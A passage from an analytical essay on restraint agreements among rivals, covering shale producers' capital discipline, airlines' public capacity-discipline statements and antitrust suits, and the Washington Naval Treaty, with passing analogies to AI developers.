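| Second quarter 2020 | 150% | Listed shale producers (Rystad Energy) |
| Fourth quarter 2022 | about 47% | Listed producers (EIA) |
| First quarter 2023 | 58% | 18 listed shale producers (Rystad Energy) |
| Second quarter 2023 | 72% | 18 listed shale producers (Rystad Energy) |
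| 2025 | about 57% | One company (EOG) |

The samples differ, so small movements from row to row mean little, but the fall from the 2010s is unmistakable.

Output rose even as the number of rigs fell. In the autumn of 2014, more than 1,900 rigs were drilling for oil and gas in the United States, and the country produced about 9 million barrels of crude a day. On 4 December 2026 there were 607 rigs, according to EconoTimes' *Baker Hughes Reports U.S. Oil and Gas Rig Count at 607 Again* (2026), and output was close to 14 million barrels a day. Companies had learned to get more oil from each well. EIA's *Improving well productivity helps U.S. oil companies increase production* (2024) covered 34 listed producers that raised crude output by 21 per cent in the two years from mid-2022, while their capital spending per barrel stayed flat after inflation. They had largely kept their promise to limit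 spending, but a competitor would have been badly wrong to take it as a promise of low output.

### Shareholders as enforcers

The producers promised restraint to their shareholders, who can punish a breach by selling their shares or voting against directors. In 2021 Scott Sheffield, then Pioneer's chief executive, said the shareholders he had spoken to would punish any company that went back to growth. A shareholder who expects new drilling to lose money has good reason to carry out that threat. Large investment funds have a further reason, because they own shares in many producers and gain from a higher oil price if all of them hold back.

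Boards also changed how they paid executives. In the 2010s many bonus formulas rewarded growth in output or reserves, so a chief executive who kept a promise of restraint would have earned less. Companies have since based bonuses more on free cash flow and return on capital. They publish these formulas each year, so outsiders can check them, but a board can rewrite them the following year.

Dividends constrain managers to some extent, because investors treat a cut in the regular dividend as bad news. But many producers kept the option of paying out less without making such a cut. Fuels Market News (2022) describes variable dividends, which rise and fall with cash flow, and one-time special payments. It also reports that producers had cut their debts by $43.1 billion in two years. That was prudent, but it made the promise to restrain drilling easier to break, since a company with little debt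 can borrow to drill.

Producers' restraint is unusually easy to check because listed companies publish audited accounts, the oilfield services company Baker Hughes counts working rigs every week, and drilling permits are public. Marcellus Drilling News' *Rig Count* (2026) lists permits by company and records that Devon dropped off the list of leading permit holders after four weeks. In terms of the repeated game described earlier, the detection lag is a few weeks to a quarter.

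Shareholders, however, enforce a good return, not restraint itself. When cash flow fell in the second quarter of 2023, listed producers raised their capital spending and spent more on acquisitions. Fuels Market News reports that they paid for this by cutting payouts 39 per cent below the 2022 quarterly average and adding $5.6 billion of net debt. Rystad expected the spike in reinvestment to be brief, and EOG's figures for 2025 fit that view. But a rival hoping for less drilling would have seen producers cut payouts first.

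### Who drilled in 2022

High oil prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine were the first severe test of the promise. West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the US benchmark crude, averaged $109 a barrel in the second quarter of 2022. EIA's *U.S. publicly traded oil companies increased shareholder returns and reduced debt* (2022) examined 49 listed producers, whose cash from operations that quarter nearly doubled from a year earlier to $40.2 billion. They invested $14.1 billion, about 30 per cent less than in an average quarter of 2017 to 2019, and their crude output rose only 1 per cent over the year. In February 2022, Sheffield had said that Pioneer would not change its growth plans even if oil reached $200.

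Private companies, which had no public shareholders to satisfy, expanded. By the same quarter their output was 14 per cent above its 2019 average, while that of listed companies was 6 per cent below. The EIA cautioned that higher service costs and supply shortages might also have held back investment. But private companies needed the same rigs, steel and sand, so shortages do not easily explain why only the listed companies lagged. Private owners' motives may explain part of the difference, because private equity firms often build up an oil company to sell it, and a growing company fetches a higher price.

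Many listed companies then bought out the private ones. In 2024, Diamondback Energy agreed to pay about $26 billion for Endeavor, one of the largest private producers in Texas. The accounting firm EY (2025) counted $206.6 billion of mergers and acquisitions in 2024, more than four times the previous year's total. Buyers assigned 42 per cent of the assets' value to land without proven reserves, up from 18 per cent, which meant they were buying places to drill later. A listed company could therefore keep its own drilling down and still grow by acquisition, and private owners who had expanded while others held back were well paid for it.

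The mergers might also make restraint easier by leaving fewer companies that have to go along with it. EY (2026) has cut its annual study from 50 companies to 40 and then to 30 as the industry consolidated. But those 30 account for only about 43 per cent of American oil and gas output, which leaves plenty of room for others to expand.

### The Hormuz disruption of 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and retaliatory attacks on shipping closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil. The oil price rose from about $65 a barrel to nearly $100 at times, according to E&E News' *Oil and gas execs less than enthusiastic about drilling more*. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) estimates that producers around the Gulf had shut in 10.9 million barrels a day at the peak in May. Brent, the international benchmark, still averaged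 $114 in September.

In March the Dallas Fed (2026), the regional branch of the US central bank that covers Texas, asked producers whether they had changed their drilling plans since January. Sixty-nine per cent of large firms had not, while 58 per cent of small firms planned more wells. Only 13 large and 21 small firms answered, so chance could account for the gap. The survey also sorts firms by size, which only roughly matches the divide between listed and private companies. But the gap is in the same direction as in 2022, and based on costs, one would expect large firms to be more likely to expand, since they needed $59 a barrel to profit from a new well and small firms needed $68.

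Some of the large firms may simply have been waiting to see whether high prices would last. A Dallas Fed economist told Mining Weekly (2026) that they usually want to see a price hold for two or three months before they change their plans. In March executives expected WTI to fall from about $95 to $74 by the end of the year, so they had little reason to drill wells that would start producing after the price had dropped. One executive told the Dallas Fed that it was hard to make long-term commitments "or to 'drill, baby, drill,'" President Trump's campaign slogan.

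Prices stayed high, and investment rose. When the Dallas Fed (2026) repeated its survey in June, 51 per cent of producers said they had increased capital spending since the previous quarter, and 9 per cent said they had cut it. But as many expected to lower spending the following year as to raise it. *US oil bosses say Iran war is disrupting long-term planning* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that executives in the September survey expected oil to end the year at $88. The rig count rose about 8 per cent, from 563 in mid-June (Oil & Gas 360, *U.S. rig count increased by 1, is at 563*, 2026) to 607 in early December.

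The effect on output was smaller than the rise in the national total. The EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) put production in the first half of 2026 about 0.3 million barrels a day higher than a year earlier. Offshore fields in the Gulf of Mexico supplied about 0.2 million of the increase, mainly from projects that started up in 2025, before the war. The agency attributed growth in the Permian Basin, the main shale region, to higher prices, but expected output there to grow by only 3 per cent for the year.

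Before the war, EOG had planned to hold its 2026 oil output at the level of late 2025. Diamondback's oil output in the second quarter was 5.9 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to StockStory's *Diamondback Energy’s (NASDAQ:FANG) Q2 CY2026* (2026), while its free cash flow more than tripled. In November it raised its dividend by 18 per cent (24/7 Wall St., *Diamondback Energy (FANG) raises its dividend 18% to $1.18 a share*, 2026). Two weeks later it agreed to buy more land and wells in the Permian from the private company Double Eagle for $2.15 billion in cash plus shares. The purchase would require no new rig, according to secwatch.observer's *Diamondback to buy Double Eagle Midland Basin assets for $2.15B cash* (2026). Shareholders will apparently accept growth that comes with a higher dividend and no extra rigs.

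### Too few good wells?

Producers would also drill less if they were running out of good places to drill, in which case depletion would explain part of their apparent discipline. Devon's chief executive, Clay Gaspar, said in November 2026, "We drilled all the easy wells yesterday." Trapnell (2026), in *Donald Trump Issued ‘Drill, Baby, Drill’ Reality Check*, quotes him alongside analysts who disagree about how much is left. Mark Finley of Rice University thought that both geology and business decisions were slowing growth. By 2023, the research firm Enverus had found that depleted fields were forcing drillers to work harder to keep output steady (EnergyNow, 2023).

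The Dallas Fed's figures suggest that large firms still had profitable wells to drill in 2026. The average oil price needed to justify a new well had risen by only a dollar in a year, to $66 a barrel, and large firms needed less. The complaint to the bank in June about a lack of acreage came from an independent producer. A company with few good sites left might still save them for a higher price, but in March executives expected the oil price to be only about $5 higher in five years than at the end of 2026, which gave companies little reason to wait.

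Geology and cost probably explain why executives generally do not expect another boom. When executives were asked in June how much American output would grow in 2027 if oil stayed at $100, $125 or $150 a barrel, their most common answer at each price was 0.25 to 0.5 million barrels a day. In 2018, with oil at about $65, output grew by 1.6 million barrels a day. If companies could repeat that growth, it is hard to believe that shareholders would still forbid it at $150.

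Where producers do choose restraint, it seems to come from self-interest. McDonnell (2026), in *Trump and an oil shock aren't enough for Texan drillers*, quotes a Permian chief executive who called "drill, baby, drill" an invitation "to commit economic suicide". A company that believes this will hold back without a promise to do so, but only for as long as it believes it.

### Agreements with rivals

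Members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) promise one another restraint by agreeing on production quotas, but they routinely exceed them. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found that they did so 96 per cent of the time between 1982 and 2009. Saudi Arabia is the only member with enough spare capacity to punish the rest, but punishing them is expensive, and it has mostly tolerated their overproduction. By the summer of 1985 it had cut its own output to about a quarter of the 1980 level to support the price while others overproduced. It then raised output sharply, and oil fell from nearly $30 a barrel to about $10 within a year. In 2025 it led an unexpectedly fast increase in output, which OPEC delegates described to reporters as partly a punishment for Kazakhstan and Iraq, both persistent overproducers.

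American companies may not legally agree with one another to limit output. In May 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an antitrust agency, accused Sheffield of trying to coordinate output with other producers and with OPEC. ExxonMobil was then buying Pioneer and planned to give him a seat on its board. The complaint cited his private messages to OPEC officials, his 2020 campaign to have Texas regulators limit output across the state, and his public remarks, including the one about shareholders punishing growth. The FTC interpreted that remark as a message to competitors as well as a statement about what investors wanted.

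Sheffield denied colluding with OPEC. So did John Hess, the head of another oil company, whom the FTC had accused of similar contacts. Pioneer said the FTC had misunderstood oil markets and misread Sheffield's intentions. Exxon settled, so no court tested the evidence. The FTC's final order, issued in January 2025, barred Exxon from appointing Sheffield to its board or using him as an adviser. It also barred Exxon from appointing almost anyone else from Pioneer to the board for five years. The commissioners had split 3–2. One dissenter, Melissa Holyoak, argued, in a passage the FTC later cited, that Exxon and Pioneer's combined share of the world market was far too small for coordination to work.

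Sheffield sued within days and petitioned the FTC in March to drop the order. The FTC refused in July, saying that only Exxon was a party to it. Two days later the commissioners set the order aside anyway, by 3–0 according to Sheffield's lawyers at McKool Smith. Holyoak and her fellow dissenter were by then two of the three commissioners. The commissioners also dropped the order against Hess, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Tosses Orders Against Exxon, Chevron Board Appointments* (2025).

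The reversal did not settle whether Sheffield had tried to organise his rivals. His public remarks would have sounded much the same if he had only been reassuring investors. A firm that wants competitors to believe in its restraint risks looking like a party to an illegal agreement, and the risk grows the more clearly it addresses them. Airlines that announced capacity discipline have faced the same suspicion, and AI companies now face an antitrust suit.

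## Airlines that announced capacity discipline in public

American airlines were promising capacity discipline about a decade before the shale producers. They did so mostly on quarterly earnings calls, where executives present results and answer stock analysts' questions, and where competitors can listen. The airlines announced no agreement and put up no deposit, so their record is a good test of whether public statements alone can hold down the output of several rivals.

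An airline's capacity is the number of seats it flies, often multiplied by the distance flown. If demand stays the same, more seats mean lower fares. An airline that cuts flights on its own loses passengers to its rivals, but it can charge more if they cut flights too.

### From emergency measure to habit

Delta, Northwest and United all went through bankruptcy between 2002 and 2007. In 2008 the recession cut demand just as jet fuel reached a record $4.81 a gallon. United's chief financial officer told analysts it was "Econ. 101" that the industry had to shrink capacity to recover its costs.

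Fuel had dropped to $1.11 a gallon by March 2009 and the recession ended that summer, but executives talked about restraint more than ever. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2023), in a passenger lawsuit against the four largest airlines, cites 39 uses of "capacity discipline" by those airlines and their predecessors in the 12 years before 2009, and 230 in the next six and a half. The two counts come from opposing sides, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the increase is too large to be explained by differences in counting.

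Mergers made joint restraint easier. Delta bought Northwest in 2008, United combined with Continental in 2010, Southwest took over AirTran in 2011, and American merged with US Airways in 2013. United's chief executive said in 2014 that the four largest carriers had held about 55 per cent of the American market in 2007 and now held more than 80 per cent. A year later, a colleague said that this had "created a discipline in this business that didn't exist previously".

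In 2010 American's chief executive told analysts that the industry's capacity should not grow faster than gross domestic product (GDP), and that December Delta's president promised to keep growth "well within GDP bounds". United later used the same yardstick. A GDP limit was closer to Schelling's advice about observable terms than a promise to grow "responsibly" would have been. According to the District Court's reading of the airlines' own figures, the four airlines kept capacity growth within GDP growth in 14 of 20 cases from 2011 to 2015, counting each airline once a year. That is a far better record than OPEC's members have with their quotas, but the airlines had chosen a limit that suited them.

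### What happened to seats after the calls

The airlines might each have chosen independently to keep capacity growth below GDP growth, so this restraint does not prove that they influenced one another. Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2022), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, looked for evidence of such influence in the number of seats on individual routes. They focused on legacy airlines, those that predate the 1978 deregulation of American air travel.

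They collected transcripts of earnings calls from late 2002 to 2016 and coded whether executives on each call discussed capacity discipline, either by name or by talking about keeping capacity in line with demand or GDP. They then matched the calls to government data on how many seats each airline flew each month on each nonstop route between two airports. Their main variable identifies routes where at least two legacy airlines competed and all of them had discussed capacity discipline.

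Suppose Delta competes with United on one route and with American on another. Delta and United have both just talked about capacity discipline, but American has not. If Delta simply intends to shrink, it should cut seats on both routes. If it cuts seats only on the route it shares with United, United's statement might explain the difference better than Delta's own plans do.

Aryal and colleagues found that airlines offered 2.02 per cent fewer seats on a route when all the legacy airlines there had discussed capacity discipline. When only some of them had discussed it, there was no such reduction. An airline that was merely telling investors its plans would have cut seats whether or not its rivals had said anything.

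### Falling demand and other explanations

Executives are likely to talk about restraint when they expect fewer passengers, so seats could fall after a call without any coordination. To address this, Aryal and colleagues controlled for each airline's usual capacity on each route, anything that affected its whole network in a given quarter, and trends at the airports at either end. A national recession or a jump in fuel prices therefore cannot explain the result by itself. They also looked at routes where a legacy airline had no competitors. Weak demand should lead to cuts there too, but they found none linked to the airline's talk of discipline. With stricter controls, the estimate fell to 1.50 per cent.

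The fall in seats could still have another explanation, because executives do not choose their words at random. If demand weakened particularly on routes two airlines shared while both were talking about discipline, the weaker demand alone would reduce seats there. The controls make this less likely but cannot rule it out.

The result is more sensitive to how a route is defined. When Aryal and colleagues treated all the airports in a city as one market, the effect disappeared unless they left out New York and Washington. There is a case for treating those cities separately, because each has several large airports and the government limits take-offs and landings at some of them. But they are also among the country's most important air travel markets, and because the result depends on how they are handled, the estimate of 2.02 per cent is less secure than it looks.

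Mark Israel, an economist who testified for the four accused airlines, found that rivals frequently started flying one another's routes. In 2011 alone, United faced new service from the other three on 18 per cent of its network. He also found that routes served only by the four had not grown more slowly than others. This does not directly contradict the study, because the study measured how seat numbers changed with talk of capacity discipline, while Israel compared growth on different kinds of route over several years. Temporary dips of 2 per cent need not add up to slower growth. But if Israel is right, the talk did not steadily reduce capacity on the routes where the four had most control.

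### The airlines that kept growing

Low-cost carriers had good reason to expand while the big airlines held back. Russell Mangum, the passengers' economist, calculated that from 2009 to mid-2015, the period of the alleged conspiracy, the four accused airlines' combined domestic capacity shrank by 3.3 per cent while that of all other airlines grew by 33.7 per cent. GDP grew by 11.1 per cent over the same period.

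If the four began with 80 to 85 per cent of the market, these figures imply that total capacity grew by only about 2 to 4 per cent. The other airlines added more seats than the four removed, but not nearly enough to keep up with economic growth, because none of them had more than 5 per cent of the market. Shale producers faced much stronger competition from outsiders.

United's lawyers noted that JetBlue and Alaska had also praised capacity discipline to investors, as evidence that the phrase was innocent. But the group that included those two airlines grew by a third, which suggests that praising capacity discipline did not commit an airline to it.

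Southwest was the most important outsider. It had begun as a low-cost carrier, but the passengers' lawyers argued that it was big enough to undo the other airlines' restraint. In March 2009 its chief executive indicated at an investment conference that Southwest would limit its capacity, and within a week the president of US Airways told investors that Southwest's desire to grow had changed. But in 2015 Southwest's capacity grew 3.8 percentage points faster than GDP, even though, according to the passengers, United and American had used stock analysts to discourage it from expanding.

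### Published schedules and vague promises

Airlines cannot keep new flights secret, because they have to sell the tickets. Delta and others publish their schedules about 330 days before departure. Plans for distant months often change, but a rival that checks schedules regularly can see an added flight within weeks of the decision and before it carries any passengers. The rival can then lower its fares immediately, without waiting for more aircraft. In the repeated game described earlier, the cheater has little or no time to profit before the others respond. United, Delta and American also exchanged confidential weekly traffic reports through their trade association from 2008 to 2015.

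In 2010 the *Atlanta Business Chronicle* reported that Delta was bringing aircraft back from storage in the desert. According to the passengers, the other airlines suspected Delta of "cheating". Delta's investor relations director wrote in a May email that the stored aircraft were only replacements. In July, when an analyst asked about an airline going on a "growth binge", US Airways' chief executive answered "it won't be us" and said that extra planes made everyone lose money. In October Delta's chief executive repeated that growth had to stay below GDP. Most of this came out in public.

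An airline can see a rival add a flight without knowing whether the rival has broken its commitment to limit capacity. Aryal and colleagues describe the monitoring as "private and noisy". A rival looking only at Seattle, for example, would have seen Delta growing aggressively, but Delta was also withdrawing flights from Cincinnati and Memphis. Even with years of data, the two sides in court could not agree on whether Delta's capacity had grown faster than GDP in 2014. Delta, defending itself against a charge of conspiracy, argued that it had exceeded GDP growth by 0.4 points, while the passengers suing it argued that it had stayed within the limit.

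Enforcement was also weak. Investors might sell an airline's shares if it added too many seats, and an announcement of new capacity could depress all airline shares, so public statements about capacity were not entirely cheap talk. But Delta kept expanding from 2013 to 2015 even though analysts called its conduct "totally unacceptable". Its lawyers pointed out that no rival had retaliated.

This probably explains why the effect was real but small. An airline that gives up one flight in 50 gains little by restoring it, especially if rivals will notice and cut fares, so even mild pressure may be enough to stop it. If airlines gave up one flight in five, the first to restore its flights would find many more passengers it could profitably carry. Rivals would see the change in its schedule, but they had no dependable way to punish it.

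### The inquiry and the lawsuits

On 30 June 2015 the Justice Department formally demanded documents from the big airlines. Its spokeswoman told CNN, in a report carried by KSL, that it was investigating "possible unlawful coordination". According to MPR News' *Justice Department investigating airlines for possible price collusion* (2015), the department asked for the airlines' communications with one another, Wall Street analysts and major shareholders about capacity, including any about "the undesirability" of an airline adding capacity.

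Aryal and colleagues found no association between talk of capacity discipline and fewer seats after July 2015. The inquiry may have made executives more careful, or made rivals take their words less seriously. But fuel had also become much cheaper since mid-2014, making extra flights more attractive, so the inquiry may not fully explain the change.

The department never brought a case. In January 2017, Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Airlines Said Unlikely to Face Antitrust Case on Capacity* quoted an unnamed source as saying that investigators had found too little evidence. The Columbian noted that analysts had criticized the inquiry from the start because airlines had been adding more seats than many investors wanted.

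Passengers began suing within days of the news in 2015, and a federal court in Washington combined their cases. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly refused to dismiss them in October 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that she pointed to executives' statements about the need for "discipline". Southwest then settled for $15 million and, according to PYMNTS (2018), promised to help the passengers pursue the other airlines. American settled for $45 million, and neither airline admitted wrongdoing. The two payments total less than 0.3 per cent of the record $21.7 billion that the airlines earned in 2015, but Delta and United could lose far more at trial because US antitrust law triples damages.

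In September 2023, Judge Kollar-Kotelly refused Delta and United's request to decide the case in their favour without a trial. American law allows companies in a concentrated industry to watch one another and independently do the same thing, so the passengers have to show that an agreement is the likelier explanation. Kollar-Kotelly agreed with them that the airlines had "exchanged assurances of commitment to a common capacity plan", and that announcements about future capacity were of no use to consumers. Insurance Journal (2023) quotes her conclusion that the airlines had practised capacity discipline "admittedly and openly". She ruled that a jury could reasonably infer a conspiracy, but did not find that there had been one. No trial or further settlement appears to have followed.

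The airlines said they were talking to investors, who had lost everything in the bankruptcies and wanted to know that managers would not overexpand again. The passengers' own expert on securities law accepted that the statements were consistent both with informing investors and with signalling to competitors. Scott Sheffield's remarks at Pioneer were ambiguous in the same way, and an AI executive's public offer to slow down if others do could be too.

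The airlines also face a suit in a Seattle federal court, this time over alleged coordination through a private data feed. Two ticket buyers accuse Delta, United, American and others of keeping fares high by sharing pricing data through an industry clearing house, according to Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange*.

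## The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 to 1936

Governments can openly agree with their rivals to limit capacity, which American airlines and oil companies cannot legally do. On 6 February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that capped their fleets of battleships, the most expensive weapons of the time. The three largest navies also agreed to scrap dozens of ships, including some still under construction, and the limits lasted almost 15 years.

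### The race and the American offer

Germany's defeat in 1918 removed Britain's main naval rival, but the winners kept building warships. The United States had approved 16 new battleships and battlecruisers in 1916, and Japan planned eight of each. Navies called both types capital ships, though battlecruisers usually had less armour and more speed than battleships, with the same guns. Japan's naval budget grew from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of all government spending, according to the historian John Maurer in *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, published in The National Interest. The navy minister, Tomosaburō Katō, had championed the programme but admitted that Japan could not keep paying for it. Britain still had the largest fleet, but many of its ships were old and its economy shrank by nearly 10 per cent in 1921.

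On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by telling each of the three largest navies which ships it should give up. The delegates had expected a speech of welcome. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) sets out the plan.

| Country | New ships to give up | Older ships to scrap | Total tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
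| United States | 15 | 15 | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 | 19 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 | 10 | 448,928 |

Britain had not yet laid down its four new ships and had already scrapped some of the old ones. Hughes also asked Japan to drop eight ships it had planned but not begun.

The United States had spent more than $330 million on its 15 new ships, and some were over 80 per cent complete. That money was gone whether or not the navy finished them, so the country sacrificed only the chance to finish them cheaply. The navy could complete a ship that was three-quarters built for another quarter of its price.

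Making the offer was a much smaller sacrifice than scrapping the ships, because Hughes promised to scrap them only if Britain and Japan accepted. If they refused, the United States would lose nothing. President Warren Harding wanted to finish the six battlecruisers, but Congress was turning against the expense. Before the conference, Harding told a friendly journalist that if the other powers would not agree, the United States would race them. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, expected them to refuse and take the blame. A president who secretly preferred to build might therefore have made the same offer. But Hughes made it publicly and in detail, so the United States would have found it very hard to back out once the others accepted. In Quek's terms, the speech tied American hands, and the sunk cost came later, when the navy broke up the ships.

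### The terms

Japan wanted a fleet 70 per cent as large as the American one, but the United States insisted on 60. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables, which confirmed press reports of what Japan would accept. Katō agreed to 60 per cent on condition that the United States and Britain stop fortifying their bases in the western Pacific. All three froze their defences on specified islands, including Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and Formosa, but not Hawaii, Singapore or Japan's main islands. Maurer says Hughes accepted the condition because he believed, rightly, that Congress would never pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime. The United States gave up bases it probably would not have built, but Japan still gained an advantage, because an American fleet crossing the Pacific would have nowhere secure to refuel and repair.

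The treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these limits on total tonnage:

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

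France had demanded 350,000 tons of capital ships and accepted less partly because the other signatories made concessions on cruisers and submarines. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The signatories also agreed not to start building capital ships for ten years, except for two that Britain could build at once and a few French and Italian replacements from 1927.

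The negotiators changed Hughes's list slightly. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship it was especially proud of, and in return the United States finished two more of its own. The United States turned another two of the 15 into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and scrapped the remaining 11. One of these, the *Washington*, was about three-quarters complete when the navy sank her as a target in 1924. Britain cancelled its four new ships and scrapped about 20 old ones. Japan sank the unfinished *Tosa* after using her for weapons tests, broke up three other new hulls and converted two into carriers.

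The treaty made the scrapping hard to reverse. Within six months, a navy had to remove or destroy a condemned ship's guns, turrets, ammunition and range-finders, and either its side armour or its engines. Within 18 months, it had to sink the ship or break it up, unless it kept the vessel as a target. A country at war could suspend most of its treaty obligations, but not the ban on turning a scrapped ship back into a warship.

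### Counting ships and weighing them

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of arms agreements between the world wars, found no sign that the negotiators had considered an inspection agency. Governments relied mostly on naval attachés, the officers they posted to one another's capitals. A battleship was about 200 metres long and took three or four years to build on one of a few very large slipways, so an attaché could hardly miss an extra one. Each signatory also had to report when it authorised a replacement ship and laid its keel, and how large the ship would be. Rivals would normally have had years to respond to an illegal battleship before it could fight.

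A ship's weight was much harder to check. The limits applied to "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Foreign observers could estimate a ship's length and width, but to calculate its weight they also needed to know how deep the hull sat, which depended on the load.

The German battleship *Bismarck* shows how hard it was to judge a ship's tonnage by sight. Germany declared her at 35,000 tons, but her standard displacement was 41,673 tons, according to the naval history site NavWeaps. Based on the site's figures, the extra weight made her sit about 1.15 metres deeper in the water. A full load of fuel and water added about 1.3 metres. An observer on the quay could therefore have mistaken the lightly loaded *Bismarck* for a legal ship with full tanks.

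Several navies took advantage of this:

- Italy's cruiser *Gorizia* displaced 11,683 tons, according to Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia*, although the limit for cruisers was 10,000. The British found out in 1936, five years after she entered service, when she had to use a dock at Gibraltar after an explosion on board.
- Several Japanese heavy cruisers were about 1,000 tons or more over the same limit. In the 1930s Japan declared the lighter *Mogami* class at 8,500 tons with 15 guns each, which British designers did not think possible. They were right to be suspicious, but reliable figures reached the West only after the war.
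- Germany had not signed the Washington treaty, but it accepted the 35,000-ton limit in a 1937 agreement with Britain. After the Royal Navy sank the *Bismarck* in May 1941, a British officer who had been there told the Daily Express (1941) that she was "certainly much bigger" than that.

The Americans also stretched the rules. The *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed about 36,000 tons, 3,000 more than the limit for converted carriers, and the navy justified the excess by citing a clause about adding protection to existing ships.

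Larger lies about tonnage were easier to detect. Germany had planned two earlier ships at 10,000 tons and then greatly enlarged them. At the Nuremberg trials, the lawyer for Erich Raeder, the former head of the German navy, asked him whether any foreign expert who saw the ships at sea would realise that 10,000 tons had become 26,000. "Yes, of course," he replied, according to a transcript on the Battleship Bismarck Website. The cheating that went undetected for years was mostly about 10 to 20 per cent, which could make a ship better protected without changing the balance between fleets.

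The 1968 study's conclusion that the signatories had honoured the naval treaties is too generous given these figures. The study also observed that there were far more violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which, unlike the naval treaties, provided for inspectors in Germany. It attributed this to the victors having imposed Versailles, whereas the naval powers had negotiated their limits. Governments tend to send inspectors where they expect cheating, and inspectors find violations that others would miss, so the comparison does not show that inspectors are useless.

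In the late 1920s and 1930s, American officers suspected that Japan was secretly fortifying islands it governed in the central Pacific. Japan let no naval observers visit, and without inspection it could not easily disprove the charge. The charge appears to have been false, since according to the study, Japanese records did not support it. But it helped convince American officials that Japan would not keep any treaty. Officers who had at first scorned inspection gradually came to want it.

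### Cruisers

Hughes had foreseen that a limit on battleships alone would leave navies free to compete in other ships. His plan capped the combined tonnage of cruisers and destroyers at 450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan, and it also capped submarines. The negotiators dropped both caps because France would not accept a low limit on submarines and Britain would not limit the small warships that hunted them. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have.

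All the main navies began building cruisers up to the maximum the treaty allowed. Few earlier cruisers had been so large or so heavily armed, so the size limit became a new standard to match. (A cap on one use of AI compute could likewise push developers into uses that were left uncapped.) Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage in the 1920s as the United States and Japan combined, according to the historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute.

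The treaty did cap carriers, but navies had so few that they still had plenty of room to build. It also let each country convert two unwanted capital ships, which made large carriers cheaper. The two that Japan converted, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. By limiting battleships, the treaty encouraged navies to develop the ships that would replace them. Its definition of a carrier covered only ships of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the small carrier *Ryūjō* to stay below that threshold.

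The naval powers first tried to limit cruisers at Geneva in 1927. France and Italy stayed away. Britain wanted about 70 cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. The talks collapsed in public anger, and two years later Congress authorised 15 more heavy cruisers.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 was more successful, partly because the Depression made every government eager to save money. It extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 and capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the cruiser limits.

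| Country | Heavy cruisers (tons) | Light cruisers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 180,000 | 143,500 |
| Britain | 146,800 | 192,200 |
| Japan | 108,400 | 100,450 |

Heavy cruisers carried guns of more than 6.1 inches, usually 8-inch. Japan was again limited to 60 per cent of the American tonnage in these ships, but the United States agreed to finish its own slowly enough that Japan would have 72 per cent in 1935. The negotiators also closed the loophole that Japan had used for the *Ryūjō*. France and Italy did not accept the new tonnage limits, so the three other powers kept the right to exceed them if shipbuilding by a country not bound by them threatened their security.

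Japan adapted to these limits too. The four *Mogami*-class ships counted as light cruisers because their guns, 15 on each ship, were 6-inch. After the treaties lapsed, Japan replaced these with 8-inch guns, converting the ships to heavy cruisers much faster than it could have built new ones. The London treaty also required Japan to disarm the battleship *Hiei*, but let it keep her for training. Japan later rearmed her, and she fought in the Second World War. The Washington treaty's stricter rules on scrapping had made this kind of reversal harder.

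### Japan gives notice

The treaty was to last until the end of 1936 and then continue indefinitely, unless a signatory gave two years' notice. If one country left, the treaty ended for all. This protected the others from being bound while a rival built freely, but it also let the least satisfied member decide how long the limits would last.

That member was Japan, where many admirals had resented the 60 per cent ratio from the beginning. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi forced the London treaty through over their objections in 1930, and an ultranationalist shot him weeks later. Opponents of the treaties then drove supporters out of senior posts in the navy. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, soon left the League of Nations, and then demanded a fleet as large as the American or British one. On 29 December 1934 it gave notice, just in time to end the Washington treaty on the earliest possible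 date. Its delegates walked out of a final conference in London in January 1936.

The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty in March 1936. It kept the 35,000-ton limit and reduced battleship guns to 14 inches, but the gun limit would return to 16 inches if Japan did not accept the lower figure by April 1937. Japan refused, and the U.S. Naval Institute (1937) reported that the American navy had chosen 16-inch guns for its next two battleships. It also mentioned rumours that Japan was planning 45,000-ton ships with 18-inch guns. The rumours were right about the guns, but the *Yamato*, which Japan began behind heavy screens in November 1937, displaced more than 60,000 tons. When Japan would not disclose its plans, the other powers used another clause in 1938 to raise their own limit to 45,000 tons.

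Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the old treaty expired. Its warship tonnage under construction rose from 139,300 at the start of 1935 to 659,000 in March 1939, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Neither Navy Was Ready* (1981).

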